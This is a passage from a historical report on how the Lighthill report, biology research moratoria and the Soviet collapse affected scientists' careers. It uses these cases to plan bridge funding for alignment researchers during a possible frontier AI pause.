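The best-documented loss is FREDDY, Edinburgh's robot, which could recognise parts with a camera and assemble them into simple toys. Michie dates its cancellation to February 1973 and the Lighthill report's publication to April. If he is right, the public controversy came too late to have ended the project, but the private version of the report, which had circulated in government since 1972, could have done so.

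Accounts of what else stopped are vague. Michie writes of a collapse of funding and a wholesale shutdown, and Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly, but neither gives an amount in pounds or a number of posts. An overview on the website that reproduces the 1973 collection describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, but adds that AI research continued and that nobody attempted another major programme until 1982. This version fits the researchers' later careers better, and it also fits Lighthill's text, which favoured two of his three categories of AI research.

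*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990), the article that Michie was answering, suggests why so mild a text did so much harm. Martin Lam was a civil servant who had sat on a government research board and a jury at about the same time. He found that in both, well-meaning people who did not know what to think waited until someone expressed a strong opinion, then formed a consensus around it. Most people in the scientific establishment had never read Lighthill's survey but knew that it was unfavourable to AI. Lam thinks that without it, committees would have gone on deciding somewhat randomly for or against AI. Michie objects that some senior figures did disagree, including a council member who was chief scientist of the General Electric Company. Lam's explanation could still hold, since a few dissenters need not change a committee's mood.

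Agar's reinterpretation is about why Lighthill wrote what he did, and it weakens the case that his report was a neutral expert verdict. Some readers take it to show that the AI winter was a myth, but it does not establish how much money British AI lost.

People at the time also disagreed about how much Britain had to lose. Michie listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses from his own department between 1968 and 1973, and thought Britain then produced a substantial share of the world's best AI research. Sutherland, who was defending the field, wrote in 1972 that Britain had little first-class basic work and that much of the work there was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. Michie rejected this but declined to argue the point himself because he had founded the oldest British group.

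Michie and Sutherland's request for a PDP-10, an American computer later renamed the DEC-10, eventually succeeded. By 1977 Edinburgh researchers had written a fast and influential DEC-10 version of Prolog, a language for logic programming (writing programs as logical statements from which the computer derives answers). They could not have done this if their group had lost all its support.

### Quarrels inside Edinburgh

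Edinburgh's AI groups were already breaking up before Lighthill started work. Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory had moved there from Cambridge in 1967 to join Michie. Gregory left in 1970, after the Medical Research Council agreed to fund a laboratory for him in Bristol. Bushell describes this as a heavy blow, because Gregory had also been doing much of the department's routine administration. The others disagreed over who should take over this work and competed for time on the computers. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department.

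Other departments were hostile as well. In a 1982 history of the field, which Agar quotes, James Fleck attributes this partly to AI's publicity but mainly to its staff doing research while their neighbours carried heavy teaching loads. Michie cites the same history as a record of the damage that Lighthill did. The two accounts are compatible, since a group with few friends in its own university is easier to cut.

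Lighthill blamed the departures on the quarrels. In a letter of November 1982 that Agar found, he told the research council's chairman that difficulties at Edinburgh had driven out both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. He claimed that his report had let the university reorganise, after which AI there flourished while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Michie wrote that the loss of funding had forced a "mass exodus" of young researchers. Both men were defending their own records. The dates support Lighthill on Gregory, who left two years before Lighthill wrote the report. They are less clear on Longuet-Higgins, who resigned in 1974. Bushell thinks that his refusal to defend the department probably hastened the move. If so, the report affected his career by worsening a quarrel, and money had little to do with it. He held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988, so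 his post did not depend on the council's opinion of AI.

### Where the researchers went

No systematic count of careers seems to exist for this case. The published biographies of well-known researchers give only a rough picture:

| Researcher | What happened | Connection with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Gregory | Edinburgh to Bristol, 1970 | None, because he left first |
| Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Edinburgh to Sussex, 1974 | Probably indirect, through the quarrel |
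| Robert Boyer | Edinburgh to SRI, a Californian research institute, 1973 | Unclear; he was American |
| J Strother Moore | Edinburgh to Xerox in California, 1973 | Probably slight; he was American and had just finished his doctorate |
| Pat Hayes | Edinburgh to Essex, 1973, then the US in 1981 | Unclear |
| Harry Barrow | Edinburgh to SRI by 1975 | Plausible, because he had worked on FREDDY |
| Robert Kowalski | Edinburgh to Imperial College London, 1975 | Unclear |
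| Stephen Salter | Stayed at Edinburgh, but changed from robotics to wave power around 1974 | Plausible, but the oil crisis also drew him |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Sussex to San Diego, 1978 | At most indirect; he had trouble finding British funding |
| Michael Brady | Essex to MIT, 1980 | Weak, because seven years had passed |

"Mass exodus" is an exaggeration for senior and later famous researchers. Michie writes that most of the displaced researchers found places overseas, but of the ten researchers in the table, three went to the United States within about two years of the report, and two of those were Americans going home. Three others moved within Britain between 1973 and 1975 and continued much the same research. The table also omits several people who stayed at Edinburgh, including James Howe, who continued the work Gregory had started; Alan Bundy, who worked on automated reasoning; and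 Rod Burstall, who turned increasingly to the theory of programming.

Michie's description may fit junior staff better. He was writing about young people whose livelihoods depended on grants, and a programmer on a two-year contract who took a job at a bank in 1974 would not have a biography. The table is also biased, as usual, towards emigrants who did well.

Some of these people would have gone to America anyway. British officials were worried enough about scientists emigrating to commission a report on the "brain drain", which appeared in 1967. Michie estimated that the American AI effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. Sutherland recommended sending good young researchers to train at the main American laboratories. He wanted them to come back, but warned that returning would be discouraging unless Britain had a machine on which they could continue their work. His warning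 suggests that keeping equipment compatible with what people use elsewhere would be a cheap way to improve the chances of researchers returning in other fields.

Many of those who stayed in research described their work as something other than AI. Longuet-Higgins worked on computer vision at Sussex as a cognitive scientist, and his earlier unit at Edinburgh had laid the foundations of that university's later department of cognitive science. Kowalski worked on logic programming, which researchers could present as computer science without mentioning AI. Pattern recognition was also safe, because Lighthill had classed it as automation. A count of people who called themselves AI researchers would therefore wrongly show many of them leaving the field.

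Michie thinks machine learning suffered more than any other branch of AI because it was hard to present as anything else, and that individuals and companies rescued parts of it without government money. Machine learning was his own subject, so he had an interest in the claim. But it is plausible, and it suggests that a loss of confidence does the most damage to work that belongs to no neighbouring discipline. In a frontier pause, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models could probably continue as a computer scientist, but it is less clear who else would pay for research on whether a model is deceiving its developers.

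### American cuts in the same years

American researchers were under pressure too. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a direct connection to a military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) increasingly wanted practical results from the AI laboratories it supported. SRI's mobile robot project, Shakey, ended in 1972, so Boyer arrived at SRI soon after it had lost a project much like the one Edinburgh was losing.

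This limits how much of the British decline one can blame on Lighthill. British and American funders had become impatient with open-ended AI research at about the same time, and the council might have become stricter without him. American AI can't serve as the unaffected comparison group that difference-in-differences requires, because it had its own shock.

The main difference was that American researchers had more outside options. The idea of AI came from the private sector, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and companies such as Xerox were again hiring AI researchers in the 1970s. An American who lost ARPA money could try a company or one of several other large laboratories without leaving the country. In Britain, most of the money for university AI came through one council, so its opinion mattered much more. American researchers seem to have understood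 this, because Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and another SRI researcher wrote two weeks later. Alignment researchers today depend on a fairly small number of funders and companies, though many could also find well-paid work elsewhere in AI.

### Alvey and the problem of staffing a revival

Official interest returned in the early 1980s, and Lam attributes this mainly to Japan's Fifth Generation programme, a large government project to build computers that could reason. In September 1982 the research council held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" and accepted its findings. A month later Needham, who had supported Lighthill's conclusions ten years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a review of British AI. Agar reports that it recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

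The Alvey programme, a five-year plan for information technology research, began in 1983 with about £350 million, roughly £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. Only part of this was for AI, and officials avoided the term. Michie says they chose "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because they were still so sensitive to Lighthill's verdict, so the stigma had outlasted the shortage of money. Logic programming, planning and search fitted under the new label, but machine learning did not.

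There is little sign that Alvey brought emigrants home. Brady, the clearest returner among the people in the table, left MIT for a chair at Oxford in 1985, but the chair was named after the oil company BP, and an Oxford professorship would have been attractive without a national programme. Hinton spent a couple of years in Cambridge from 1980, before Alvey existed, and then went back to the United States. In 1985, while Alvey was under way, Yorick Wilks left Essex to run a laboratory in New Mexico. These are only three cases, but by then the emigrants of the 1970s had posts, students and often families abroad, and a five-year programme was a weak reason to return.

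Alvey had to rely mainly on people who had stayed in Britain and on new recruits. From 1983 the government created extra university lectureships for young researchers, some in information technology. Sutherland had foreseen the difficulty in 1972, when he advised against spending even £1 million on basic AI at once, because Britain had too few first-class researchers to use it well. He recommended five to seven years of generous support for the few who were good enough, with plenty of studentships for them to train others. If the council had followed that advice, those students would have been finishing their doctorates just as the Japanese programme began.

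## Biologists during the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses

Biologists have stopped experiments several times because the results might harm the public. Unlike the aerospace engineers, most of those affected kept their jobs and most of their funding, so these restrictions resemble a frontier pause more closely than a budget cut does. Few biologists are known to have moved during the earlier halts, and the best-known of those who did came back. The US restrictions that began in 2025 have been harsher, and have halted research that seems to have had little to do with the danger.

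### From a voluntary halt to a city ban

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The technique was new in the early 1970s, when Paul Berg of Stanford planned to use it on a virus that causes tumours in animals. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, he dropped the experiment and helped persuade colleagues to observe a moratorium. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international meeting could discuss the risks.

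The meeting took place about seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. The scientists there agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's apparent risk, and that a few experiments should stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the laboratories it supported.

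There seems to be no record of anyone leaving the field or the country over this first halt. It covered only some experiments, so laboratories had plenty of other work and could prepare for the restart. Stanford even applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974.

A city government, rather than scientists, imposed the next halt. Harvard wanted to build a high-security laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. The ban ended in February 1977, after a panel of residents recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards.

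While the ban was in force, people disagreed about whether it would drive scientists away. McGinn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, reported that David Baltimore of MIT expected many top researchers to leave. The chairman of Harvard's biology department knew of nobody there who would. A Harvard historian of science suspected that Baltimore was trying to pressure the panel. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter, so he was willing to accept a halt run by scientists but not one run by a city council.

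McGinn found that the ban had directly affected only one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis. That was probably an undercount, because Maniatis worked with others. One of them, the postdoctoral researcher Lydia Villa-Komaroff, also moved her experiments out of the city. But nothing suggests that the exodus Baltimore predicted took place.

### Did Maniatis and Gilbert really leave?

Maniatis left Harvard partly because of the Cambridge ban, and he went to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State before moving to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The usual account is roughly right, but it leaves out the first move and treats the ban as the only reason. Maniatis had just become an assistant professor when the council voted, and Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis* quotes him as saying that he never moved into his new laboratory. James Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, offered him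 space there. His group finished the experiment that the ban had interrupted, copying a rabbit gene, before the end of 1976, so the move delayed that project by a few months at most.

The longer absence had more than one cause. Maniatis (2012), in *On the road from classical to modern molecular biology*, writes that when the council extended the ban in October 1976, he realised he could not build a competitive programme at Harvard. Cold Spring Harbor did not have enough room for him, and Caltech offered him a job. The Lasker Foundation's *Following a Different Track* instead attributes the move to the national guidelines, which required a containment laboratory that Caltech had and Harvard didn't. Cambridge had already lifted its ban when he accepted the offer in 1977.

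These accounts are consistent. Maniatis had already told McGinn in December 1976 that he might not return even if the city lifted the ban, and when it did, the lack of a suitable laboratory still kept him away. The seven-month ban thus contributed to an absence of about four years.

Few researchers have outside options as good as Maniatis's. His new head of department, Robert Sinsheimer, was a well-known opponent of recombinant DNA research. When a leading Harvard critic phoned to complain about the offer, Sinsheimer replied that he opposed the work as a private citizen but had a duty as chairman to recruit outstanding scientists.

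Maniatis decided to return to Harvard in 1980, partly because NIH had relaxed its containment rules, according to the Lasker Foundation's profile. He may have had other reasons, since he founded a company that year with Mark Ptashne, his former supervisor at Harvard. Villa-Komaroff had returned to Harvard in 1977 and joined Walter Gilbert's group.

Gilbert also went abroad, taking a group of students and postdocs to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment, to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. He went because the national rules demanded much stricter containment for human insulin than for the rat insulin his group had already worked on. People often connect the trip with the wrong restriction. The caption to an interview with him, DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, attributes it to a moratorium, but Chira (1978),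 *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, dates it to August 1978, a year and a half after the Cambridge ban had ended.

Chira wrote that the experiment was possible only in Britain, because regulations there were less stringent. Gilbert's own description suggests that his group went mainly for access to a sufficiently secure laboratory. Everyone had to change clothes and shower on the way in and out, and there were gas masks in case of an alarm. The group worked there for a month and then flew home, so this was a long working visit rather than a relocation.

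It also failed. Back at Harvard, the researchers discovered that their equipment had carried traces of rat DNA from earlier work and that they had isolated the rat gene again. They planned another attempt for January, but in September the Californian company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria, using an artificial gene that did not require such strict containment. Contamination could have ruined the experiment at Harvard too, but a team with one month in a borrowed laboratory had little chance to notice the mistake and start again.

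All three of these scientists came back. They needed rules that let them do their experiments at home, not an end to the rules. NIH did not propose replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines until August 2026, about 50 years after introducing them.

### The virus experiments of 2011 to 2017

Gain-of-function research here means work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. It became controversial in 2011, when two groups announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. They did not resume until January 2013.

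The government imposed the next halt in October 2014, after accidents with pathogens at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for work that might make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or easier to spread among mammals through the air. The pause applied to every federal agency, so a virologist could not turn to a different one for the money. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and that agencies could exempt work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

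HHS, the US health department, stopped ongoing projects that it funded by contract and asked researchers with grants to pause theirs voluntarily. The pause covered 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. According to press reports from December 2017, when the pause ended, NIH had exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. If so, the pause applied to only about half of the projects for its whole length.

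Laboratories stopped some experiments and continued others. Kawaoka told NPR that he would pause further studies of how H5N1 spreads, although the government had approved them. He was also waiting for NIH to say whether the pause covered some of his other projects, so uncertainty delayed more work than the rule did. He warned that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs.

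NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that HHS released, on the same day, a framework for deciding which risky projects to fund. In 2019 the journal Science reported that HHS had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, the two scientists whose experiments had started the dispute. Both were therefore still in the field and ready to resume more than four years after the pause began.

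No virologist seems to have publicly left the field or moved abroad because of this pause. But nobody seems to have checked systematically, and junior researchers could have left unnoticed.

### The suspensions that began in 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a new policy within months. NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. It identified 40 projects that summer.

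About half of the suspended projects were on tuberculosis, an odd target for a rule meant to prevent pandemics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, notes that tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the suspended projects studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter objecting that some of the forbidden tuberculosis experiments had been standard practice for more than 40 years.

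The clearest account of how this affected researchers comes from Christopher Brooke's laboratory at the University of Illinois. Brooke studied how seasonal flu evolves, using strains from about 15 years earlier to which many people probably had some immunity. In November 2025 NIH cancelled his grant and gave him 48 hours to stop. *UI researcher loses grant funding amid NIH shakeup* (The Daily Illini, 2026) reports that he offered to change the parts that worried officials, but they refused. He said his programme officer told him that the grant had violated "guidelines that don't exist".

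Brooke did not dismiss anyone at first. His doctoral students moved to teaching jobs, which covered their salaries but not the experiments they needed for their degrees. In January 2026 he expected to start letting people go by the summer. Because his students were still at the university, a survey that winter would have counted them as having stayed in research, even though their own projects had stalled.

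The new policy came out in July 2026, almost 15 months after the order. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research and applies to all pathogens, whereas the 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses. An independent board will assess unclear cases. Scientists who break the rules could lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH said the 40 projects would stay suspended.

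Some people who favour tighter control are unhappy with the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter control for years, thinks officials could apply it in ways "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is intended to discourage all infectious-disease research. Allen Segal of the ASM fears the penalties will push scientists away from valuable work.

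These are predictions, and figures on departures do not seem to exist yet. Researchers can still look for private money, as US stem-cell scientists did after 2001, but that option may not last. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a government working group will also consider controls on privately funded research.

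### Length, consent and a way back

The five halts differed in how long they lasted and in what researchers could expect at the end:

| Halt | Announced length | Actual length | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt on some gene splicing, 1974 | Until an international meeting | 7 months | Precautions matched to risk |
| Cambridge ban, 1976 | 3 months | 7 months | City rules with extra safeguards |
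| Voluntary bird-flu halt, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | Researchers ended it themselves |
| Federal funding pause, 2014 | Until a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Exemptions, then review of each project |
| Federal suspensions, 2025 | Until a new policy | More than a year, and continuing after the policy came out | None so far for the 40 projects |

The two halts with a fixed length both lasted longer than planned, Cambridge's about twice as long and the bird-flu halt six times as long. Anyone planning for a 60-day or 90-day AI pause should probably arrange bridge funding for much longer.

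Short duration can't be the whole reason so few people left, because the leading virologists also stayed through a pause of more than three years. Like the gene splicers of 1974, they had salaries and plenty of permitted research close to their own. I suspect these mattered more than the length of the pause.

A clear procedure for resuming work probably helped too. In 2014 virologists could apply for exemptions, and about half of the projects apparently received one. Brooke could not find out which rule he had broken, so he could not redesign his project to comply. But permission alone is not enough, since the end of the city ban was little use to Maniatis without a containment laboratory.

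Researchers' consent to a pause seems to have mattered less for keeping them in the field than for making a voluntary halt possible. Kawaoka objected to the 2014 pause but complied, and Scientific American quoted another microbiologist, Arturo Casadevall, calling it "a knee-jerk reaction". Their opposition did not lead to any known wave of departures. The 1974 halt depended on consent because nobody could have enforced it. Consent may also have influenced the rules that followed, because the people who wrote them understood the experiments and wanted most of them to continue.

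I largely agree with the objection that two small, elite fields prove little. The 2014 pause covered 21 projects. If a few junior researchers on each had quit, the specialism would have suffered a serious loss that outsiders would hardly have noticed. Maniatis had offers from the director of a famous laboratory and a Caltech chairman within about a year, so his case is a poor guide to what an ordinary postdoc could have done. But prominent scientists also find it easiest to leave, so it is still informative that most of them stayed or came back.

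The comparison is also weak because the gene splicers and flu virologists were doing the work that people feared, which makes them more like capabilities researchers than alignment researchers. In a frontier pause, alignment researchers would be closer to the tuberculosis and antibody scientists of 2025, whose work was meant to protect people but fell under a broad definition of dangerous research.

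## Soviet scientists after 1991 and the grants meant to keep them

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its scientists had the opposite problem to the gene splicers and flu virologists. They were freer than before to travel and work with foreigners, but their pay became almost worthless. Far more of them left science than left the country. Their case is also unusually good evidence on bridge funding, because one large emergency programme chose its recipients by a rule simple enough for an economist to later estimate the money's effects.

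### The money went first and the people followed

At the end of the 1980s about 97% of the money for Soviet science came from the central budget, so scientists had almost no other source of funding when that budget collapsed. According to Dezhina and Graham's *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (2002), Russian federal spending on civilian science had fallen about fivefold since 1990. Graham's later essay *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a tenfold fall in the science budget between 1991 and 1999. Even a fivefold fall is far worse than anything American physicists or engineers went through after Apollo.

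The official statistics that Dezhina and Graham collected show that staff numbers fell more slowly than funding at first:

| | 1991 | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State money for civilian science, as a share of national output | 1.03% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.34% | 0.28% |
| People working in research, as a share of the 1990 number | 86% | 79% | 57% | 51% | 44% |

Funding as a share of economic output almost halved in a single year, but the largest loss of staff came over the following two years. Emergency money could therefore still reach many people before they left. The delay was probably shorter than the staff figures suggest, because institutes kept "ghost members" on their books who earned their living elsewhere. By one anecdotal estimate, only about a tenth of researchers were working full time in science and technology.

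Many people had little choice. Scientists' average pay fell to tenth among eleven branches of the economy, above only culture and the arts. Some told the economist Ina Ganguli that they had earned $7 a month. According to PONARS Eurasia, staff at one of Russia's main nuclear weapons centres had gone unpaid for more than five months in 1996.

Some departures did not harm research. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, describe the Soviet research system as inefficient and even bloated, with poor results for its size. But the people who leave because of low pay are not necessarily the least useful.

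### Ten left science for every one who emigrated

There is no reliable count of the researchers who emigrated. Estimates for 1993 to 1996 range from about 7,000 to between 30,000 and 40,000. The science ministry recorded about 2,000 permanent departures a year from 1991 to 1996. Researchers who left science but stayed in Russia are even harder to count, but Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that ten moved to other sectors at home for each one who went abroad. Schweitzer (2000) similarly thought in *Swords into Market Shares* that more than 95% of researchers looking for a new profession stayed in Russia.

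Many of those who went abroad left science too. Only 20 to 40% of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993, when the outflow was greatest, stayed in research. If both estimates are right, out of every 110 people who left Russian science then, 100 took other work at home, 10 went abroad, and only two to four of those 10 continued as scientists. Earlier emigrants, who left in the late 1980s and early 1990s, were often already well known abroad, and about 70% of them continued their careers. Even research jobs abroad were not always secure, and the cancellation of the Super Collider left Russian physicists stranded in Texas.

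The emigrants were few but unusually productive. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists who were publishing in the top Soviet journals just before the collapse. Those who emigrated were younger, more often men, and among the more productive. Losing one of them could easily matter more to a research field than losing several scientists to trade or banking.

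### What $500 did

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million on former Soviet science, and created the International Science Foundation to distribute it. The first grants were $500 each, about a year's salary. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) counts more than 26,000 recipients, so these grants cost only about $13 million.

The foundation wanted to pay people within months and had no time to judge proposals. It gave the money to any applicant who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and had spent no more than three months of that year working abroad. Applicants also had to promise to spend most of 1993 on their research, but nobody checked whether they did.

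Ganguli compared people on either side of the cutoff, because comparing all recipients with everyone else would exaggerate the grant's benefit. Productive scientists were more likely both to qualify and to stay in science anyway. Suppose that two Moscow physicists each published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper, which came out in 1987 for one of them and 1988 for the other. Only the physicist with the 1988 paper qualified. A few months' difference in publication date has little to do with talent or ambition, so a later gap between two such groups probably comes from the grant.

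Only 26% of scientists just above the cutoff received a grant, because many eligible people never applied. Just below it, 11% are recorded as recipients, which Ganguli attributes to mistakes in matching names and publication records. Publishing the earlier paper in 1988 instead of 1987 therefore raised the chance of a grant by about 15 percentage points.

Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4% of the group just above the cutoff were still publishing, compared with 49.5% of the group just below. If the grant caused this gap of 5.9 points, and only 15 in every 100 people owed their grant to the cutoff, the effect on those 15 must have been much larger. Dividing 5.9 by 0.148, the exact difference in grant receipt, gives about 40 points. Ganguli's main estimates use 2,602 scientists over a wider range of years and allow for trends, but they rest on the same idea:

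| Outcome | Average just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points (not significant) |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points (not significant) |

The grant roughly doubled output in the first four years. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, kept people in science and had long-lasting effects.

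The 41-point estimate is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from below 10 points to above 70, because dividing by such a small difference in grant receipt magnifies any error almost sevenfold. "Staying in science" also means publishing at least one paper that the database covers, so a scientist who kept a post but published nothing in it counts as a leaver. The effect on staying is significant only in later years, though one would expect a year's pay to have its clearest effect in the worst years. Papers already in progress may have hidden some early departures. In the method's favour, Ganguli repeated the comparison around a false cutoff of four papers, where everyone was eligible, and found no jump in grants or later output.

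The grants' effect on staying came from scientists outside Moscow. Moscow had more private jobs, more foreign funders and higher living costs, so a $500 grant mattered less there.

The evidence on emigration is weak. Ganguli estimates that the grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points in Moscow alone, which is statistically significant but hard to take literally. Only 10% of the whole group just below the cutoff emigrated, so the Moscow scientists whose grants depended on the rule would have had to be at least three times as likely as that group to leave without a grant. The comparison also includes only scientists who were still publishing, and the grant itself affected who kept publishing.

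A second grant had the opposite effect. The foundation gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to divide among their research teams. Ganguli found that these leaders published about 8% more than matched scientists who had narrowly missed out, and that their emigration rate was 5.7 percentage points higher. She suggests that the money kept them productive long enough to find a job abroad. That result might be acceptable to a funder that wants to keep a field alive, but not to one that wants to keep a team in place.

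Grantees became sceptical that the foundation's programmes prevented emigration. In 1995 almost a quarter of those surveyed thought they did. By 1998 nearly all thought the foundation could not solve the problem and at best delayed some departures. This is consistent with Ganguli's main result, which is about scientists leaving science, a larger loss than emigration.

### Weapons scientists and the offers they might accept

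Western governments worried more about a bomb designer taking a job in Iran or North Korea than about the decline of Russian physics. Schweitzer estimated that about 60,000 former Soviet specialists had skills that such a state could use, about half of them from the aerospace industry. Officials in Washington had earlier used a figure of about 500 because they counted only people who could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer thought most such states already had people to lead their programmes and needed engineers who could solve practical problems.

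The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) to fund civilian research by former Soviet weapons researchers. It began work in 1994 and paid teams that included at least some of these researchers. By the end of 2007 it had spent $785 million on 2,578 projects with about 69,000 participants, or roughly $11,000 per participant.

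The US State Department paid for a survey to find out whether the programme worked. Theodore Gerber and Deborah Ball had a Russian polling firm interview 602 physicists, chemists and biologists between November 2002 and January 2003. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of the results, reports that about 21% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not.

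*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) judges the programmes an overall success, which is more than a single survey can support. Western funders chose their grantees, and a scientist with good foreign contacts may have had less reason to consider working in North Korea even without a grant. Russian grants showed no similar link with willingness to work in rogue states. This suggests that not every successful applicant would have given the same answers, but Western contacts could still explain the difference. The interviewers also told people that the study would help evaluate Western programmes, so grantees had a reason to give the answer their funders wanted.

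The sample missed many of the scientists who mattered most to a survey about leaving, including many who had already left. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so these 602 interviews took place only at open institutes that did some civilian research. Of the scientists on the original list, 83 had left their institute and 130 were abroad or far away, and the pollsters replaced them with people who were still there.

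The survey also measured only intentions, and the available evidence suggests that few people acted on them. The mass exodus of weapons specialists that the press predicted in 1992 never came. Schweitzer describes Moscow physicists who were repairing video recorders to survive and said they had turned down offers from the Middle East. He guessed that several hundred Russian researchers were on temporary contracts in countries of concern in 1996, but that figure includes researchers of every kind, not just weapons specialists. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, about 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

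The survey answers therefore probably overstate how many people would have moved. They could also miss some of the danger, because scientists could pass on knowledge without moving. In 1998, for example, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a St Petersburg technical university on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson, 2000). A handful of such cases could be disastrous if the knowledge was about weapons. But losing a few people seldom decides whether a research field survives, so the known departures matter more than the 21% for that question.

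### The price of keeping a scientist

Ganguli calculates that the $500 grants produced extra papers at about $100 each. By the same method, if 41 of every 100 recipients near the cutoff were still publishing in 1998–2002 because of the grant, each extra scientist retained cost about $1,200. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the cost could be from about $700 to $7,000. These amounts are tiny because Russian wages had collapsed, so salaries are a more useful measure. The central estimate is about two and a half years' pay for each additional person still publishing five to nine years later. It applies to scientists with modest publication records and is weak evidence about top scientists.

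No such calculation is possible for the ISTC, because nobody knows what its participants would have done without it. Its projects usually lasted one or two years. Officials and weapons scientists expected the economic crisis to last only a few years, after which Russian ministries and companies would take over the funding. Neither did so on any scale, and many projects ended with their first grant. Schweitzer thought most projects had been too close to basic research to interest companies. In 2010, Russia announced that it would leave the centre, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*.

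A single payment of $500 had lasting effects, though longer and larger projects often had none. One likely reason is that most of Soros's grantees did basic research in institutes that survived. Russian institutes closed much more slowly than their staff left, so a scientist who got through 1993 still had a post and colleagues. Bridge funding for alignment researchers would probably also depend on their institutions surviving, and would do less for researchers who had already lost their team or computing access.

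The grants did not restore Russian science to its earlier state. They were too small for expensive equipment, and institutes had almost stopped buying equipment so that they could pay salaries. The share of researchers in their thirties fell from 24% in 1994 to 18% in 1998. The government started paying science the sums it had promised only in 1999, by which time almost 17% of Russian research spending came from abroad. Staff numbers stopped falling at about 45% of the 1990 level. Very few of the researchers who had emigrated came back, and a fair number of those who did went into management or programming instead of fundamental research.

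## Physicists after the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled in 1993

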